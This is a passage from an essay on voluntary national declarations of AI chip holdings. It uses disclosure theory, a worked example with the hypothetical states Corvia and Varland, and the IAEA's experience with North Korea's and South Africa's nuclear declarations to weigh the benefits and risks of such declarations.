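The first failure affects only states that want to look harmless, because they would have to prove that they have no more than a certain number of chips, and they can't do that without inspections. A state that wants to look strong can prove that it has at least a certain number, so if it claims to have many and offers no proof, others may reasonably suspect that it has few.

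The third failure gives a silent state an excuse. If Corvia doesn't know whether Varland's officials have counted their chips, it can't tell whether they are silent because they are hiding the number or because they don't know it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* finds that full truth-telling breaks down when the receiver also has this kind of doubt about the sender. A state that has reported for years loses the excuse of ignorance if it suddenly stops, as China did when it stopped reporting its plutonium.

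Experiments support the last row. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) gave one player a secret number from 1 to 5, which the player could report truthfully or withhold. A second player guessed the number, and the first earned more if the guess was high. In theory, only players with a 1 would withhold their number, so guessers should have treated silence as a 1. But over 45 rounds they consistently guessed too high after a silence, so players with low numbers often gained by withholding them. Guesses improved when the researchers told the guessers how often players with each number had reported. Nobody could compile the same statistics for governments, because the holdings of governments that stay silent are unknown.

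A declaration of compute fits neither theory exactly. The sender can lie, unlike Milgrom's salesman, but may suffer direct consequences for lying that models of cheap talk leave out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyzes this middle case. How much a lie hurts the sender depends on whether evidence turns up later, and so do some of the other uses of a declaration.

### Uses that don't depend on trust

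A declaration can be useful even to a reader who doesn't believe it:

| Use | Does it need later evidence? |
|---|---|
| Officials collect data that they didn't have | No |
| Other states learn of sites or projects they didn't know about | No, if the state had no reason to invent them |
| Experts start asking one another questions | No, but the answers are easier to judge with evidence |
| Later evidence can contradict a fixed figure | Yes |
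| Inspectors have a baseline if a treaty ever follows | Yes |

The earlier example can be extended to include the fourth use. After the low declaration, Corvia thought there was a 71 per cent chance that Varland was hiding nothing. Corvia could then compare the declared figure with sales records and satellite images. The comparison would show a discrepancy for 30 per cent of honest states, because the records are poor, and for 60 per cent of states that hide something. If Corvia finds no discrepancy, its confidence that Varland is hiding nothing rises to 81 per cent. If it finds one, its confidence falls to 56 per cent. Neither result is conclusive, but Corvia could not make the comparison without a declared figure.

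### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not give the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material until 4 May 1992. An inspection agreement required that declaration, so the case is at best a partial guide to what a voluntary declaration could do.

North Korea's declaration was informative even though part of it was false. Before it, the IAEA officially knew of only a small research reactor and an experimental assembly, according to Fischer (1997) in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*. The declaration added another working reactor, a fuel factory, a plant for separating plutonium and two much larger reactors under construction, one of which could have produced enough plutonium each year for five to ten warheads. A British minister told Parliament that month that the IAEA had described the inventory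 in a press release but kept further details confidential (Hansard, 1992).

North Korea also showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, and said it had separated this in a single operation in 1990 and had no more. The inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste, which should have matched if both came from that operation. From July 1992, the results showed that the samples matched neither each other nor the declared history of the fuel, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The agency's analyses pointed to several operations, so North Korea had probably separated more than it declared. Nobody outside the country could tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

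The false claim of 100 grams was easy to test because it was so specific. A vaguer statement about "some research" would have been much harder to disprove. But the test needed samples that only inspectors could collect, so without inspectors, outsiders would have had no such evidence against the claim.

Satellite images helped the IAEA check North Korea's list of sites, and analysts could check a list of data centres in the same way. The United States gave the agency images of two structures that were missing from the declaration and looked like stores for nuclear waste. North Korea had disguised them with trees and other camouflage. But the images could not show how much waste was inside. When IAEA officials briefly visited one of the sites in September 1992, they saw a one-storey building, and later information indicated that it had another level underground.

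The experts also asked questions for months, by cable and at meetings in Vienna and North Korea. According to an IAEA statement, errors in such reports are common and closer investigation normally clears them up. In this case, investigation resolved some minor inconsistencies but not the major ones. North Korea refused access to the two sites, saying they were military and the agency had relied on another country's information. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach of its inspection agreement. At the end of 1995 the agency still could not confirm that the declaration was complete.

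A state that had made a voluntary declaration could have refused every request without breaching any obligation. Other governments would still have drawn conclusions from the refusal but, unlike the IAEA, they would have had no breach to report to the UN Security Council.

### South Africa's uranium

South Africa's inventory appears to have been accurate, but it didn't mention that the country had built nuclear weapons. The government had completed six bombs and part of a seventh before it decided to dismantle them. Workers had removed and melted down all the highly enriched uranium by 6 September 1991, ten days before the inspection agreement took effect. South Africa could therefore list the uranium truthfully as part of its stock on 30 September without saying what it had been for.

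Inspectors spent about two years testing the inventory. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), South Africa first offered the operating records of a closed enrichment plant, but the inspectors considered them insufficient. South Africa then added accounts, import data and records of electricity use. The agreement required operators to keep records for only five years, but many records went back to the mid-1970s. The inspectors took samples and visited every site they asked to see.

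The uranium accounts did not balance at first, partly because the plant's managers had never carefully measured the leftover depleted uranium. In September 1992 the team reported that it had found "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete, which was a weaker claim than saying it was complete. A year later, after four more visits and a review of thousands of records, the team had largely explained the discrepancy at the plant that made the weapons uranium. A second plant's discrepancy remained unresolved, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). By then the agency had carried out more than 150 inspections.

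Even so, the inspections had not produced an official account of the bombs. In 1992 the team visited a military site in the Kalahari and found no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear device there. After South Africa's president announced the former weapons programme in March 1993, the IAEA's next report described two shafts at the site, which the programme had dug in the 1970s for underground tests and then abandoned.

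Inspectors then used the inventory as a baseline. They audited uranium transfers between the weapons maker and the state atomic energy company, and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium had come back and was already under inspection. They could not do the same for natural and depleted uranium, because nobody had recorded those transfers. Officials had also destroyed most of the programme's classified documents by the day before the announcement.

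Demetrius Perricos, one of the inspectors, explained the change in the agency's thinking in an interview for PNNL, an American government laboratory. After Iraq and North Korea, he and his colleagues concluded that "correctness is not good enough". They also had to establish completeness, meaning that nothing was missing.

A government that wants its chip declaration to be checkable later should therefore keep its invoices, electricity records and lists of retired chips. Keeping them costs little, and the inspectors in South Africa could hardly have done their work without such records.

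### When a declaration does harm

An incomplete declaration can make other states more suspicious than they were before it. Fischer writes that North Korea's refusal of inspections deepened suspicions about its programme. A state caught making an incomplete declaration may also be less willing to be open again. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA legal official, told NK News that North Korea probably still has "residual angst" about the agency and is unlikely to invite inspectors back voluntarily.

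Honest figures can arouse suspicion too. South Africa's inventory included a large amount of weapons-grade uranium metal, which made inspectors suspect a past weapons programme. They were right, but a country might also have an innocent reason for an odd entry. In the example above, 30 per cent of honest states would show a discrepancy, and without inspectors they might struggle to prove that they had been honest.

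The opposite danger is that a rival believes a false declaration. Baliga and Sjöström describe the naval agreement of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British. The British found Hitler's true strength difficult to assess but thought trusting him was a chance worth taking. In 1940 his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, boasted that Germany had kept its enemies in the dark about its goals until it was well armed. The 1935 agreement limited weapons rather than declaring them, but a falsely low chip count could have the same effect if it led a rival to postpone its own preparations.

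Whether Corvia should take that risk depends on what it would gain and lose. Suppose that postponing a new data centre would save it $1 billion if Varland's declaration was true and cost it $4 billion if it was false. Postponing is worthwhile only if Corvia is more than 80 per cent sure that the declaration is true. The declaration alone brought its confidence to 71 per cent, so it should build. If it later found no discrepancy, its confidence would be 81 per cent, just enough to justify postponing.
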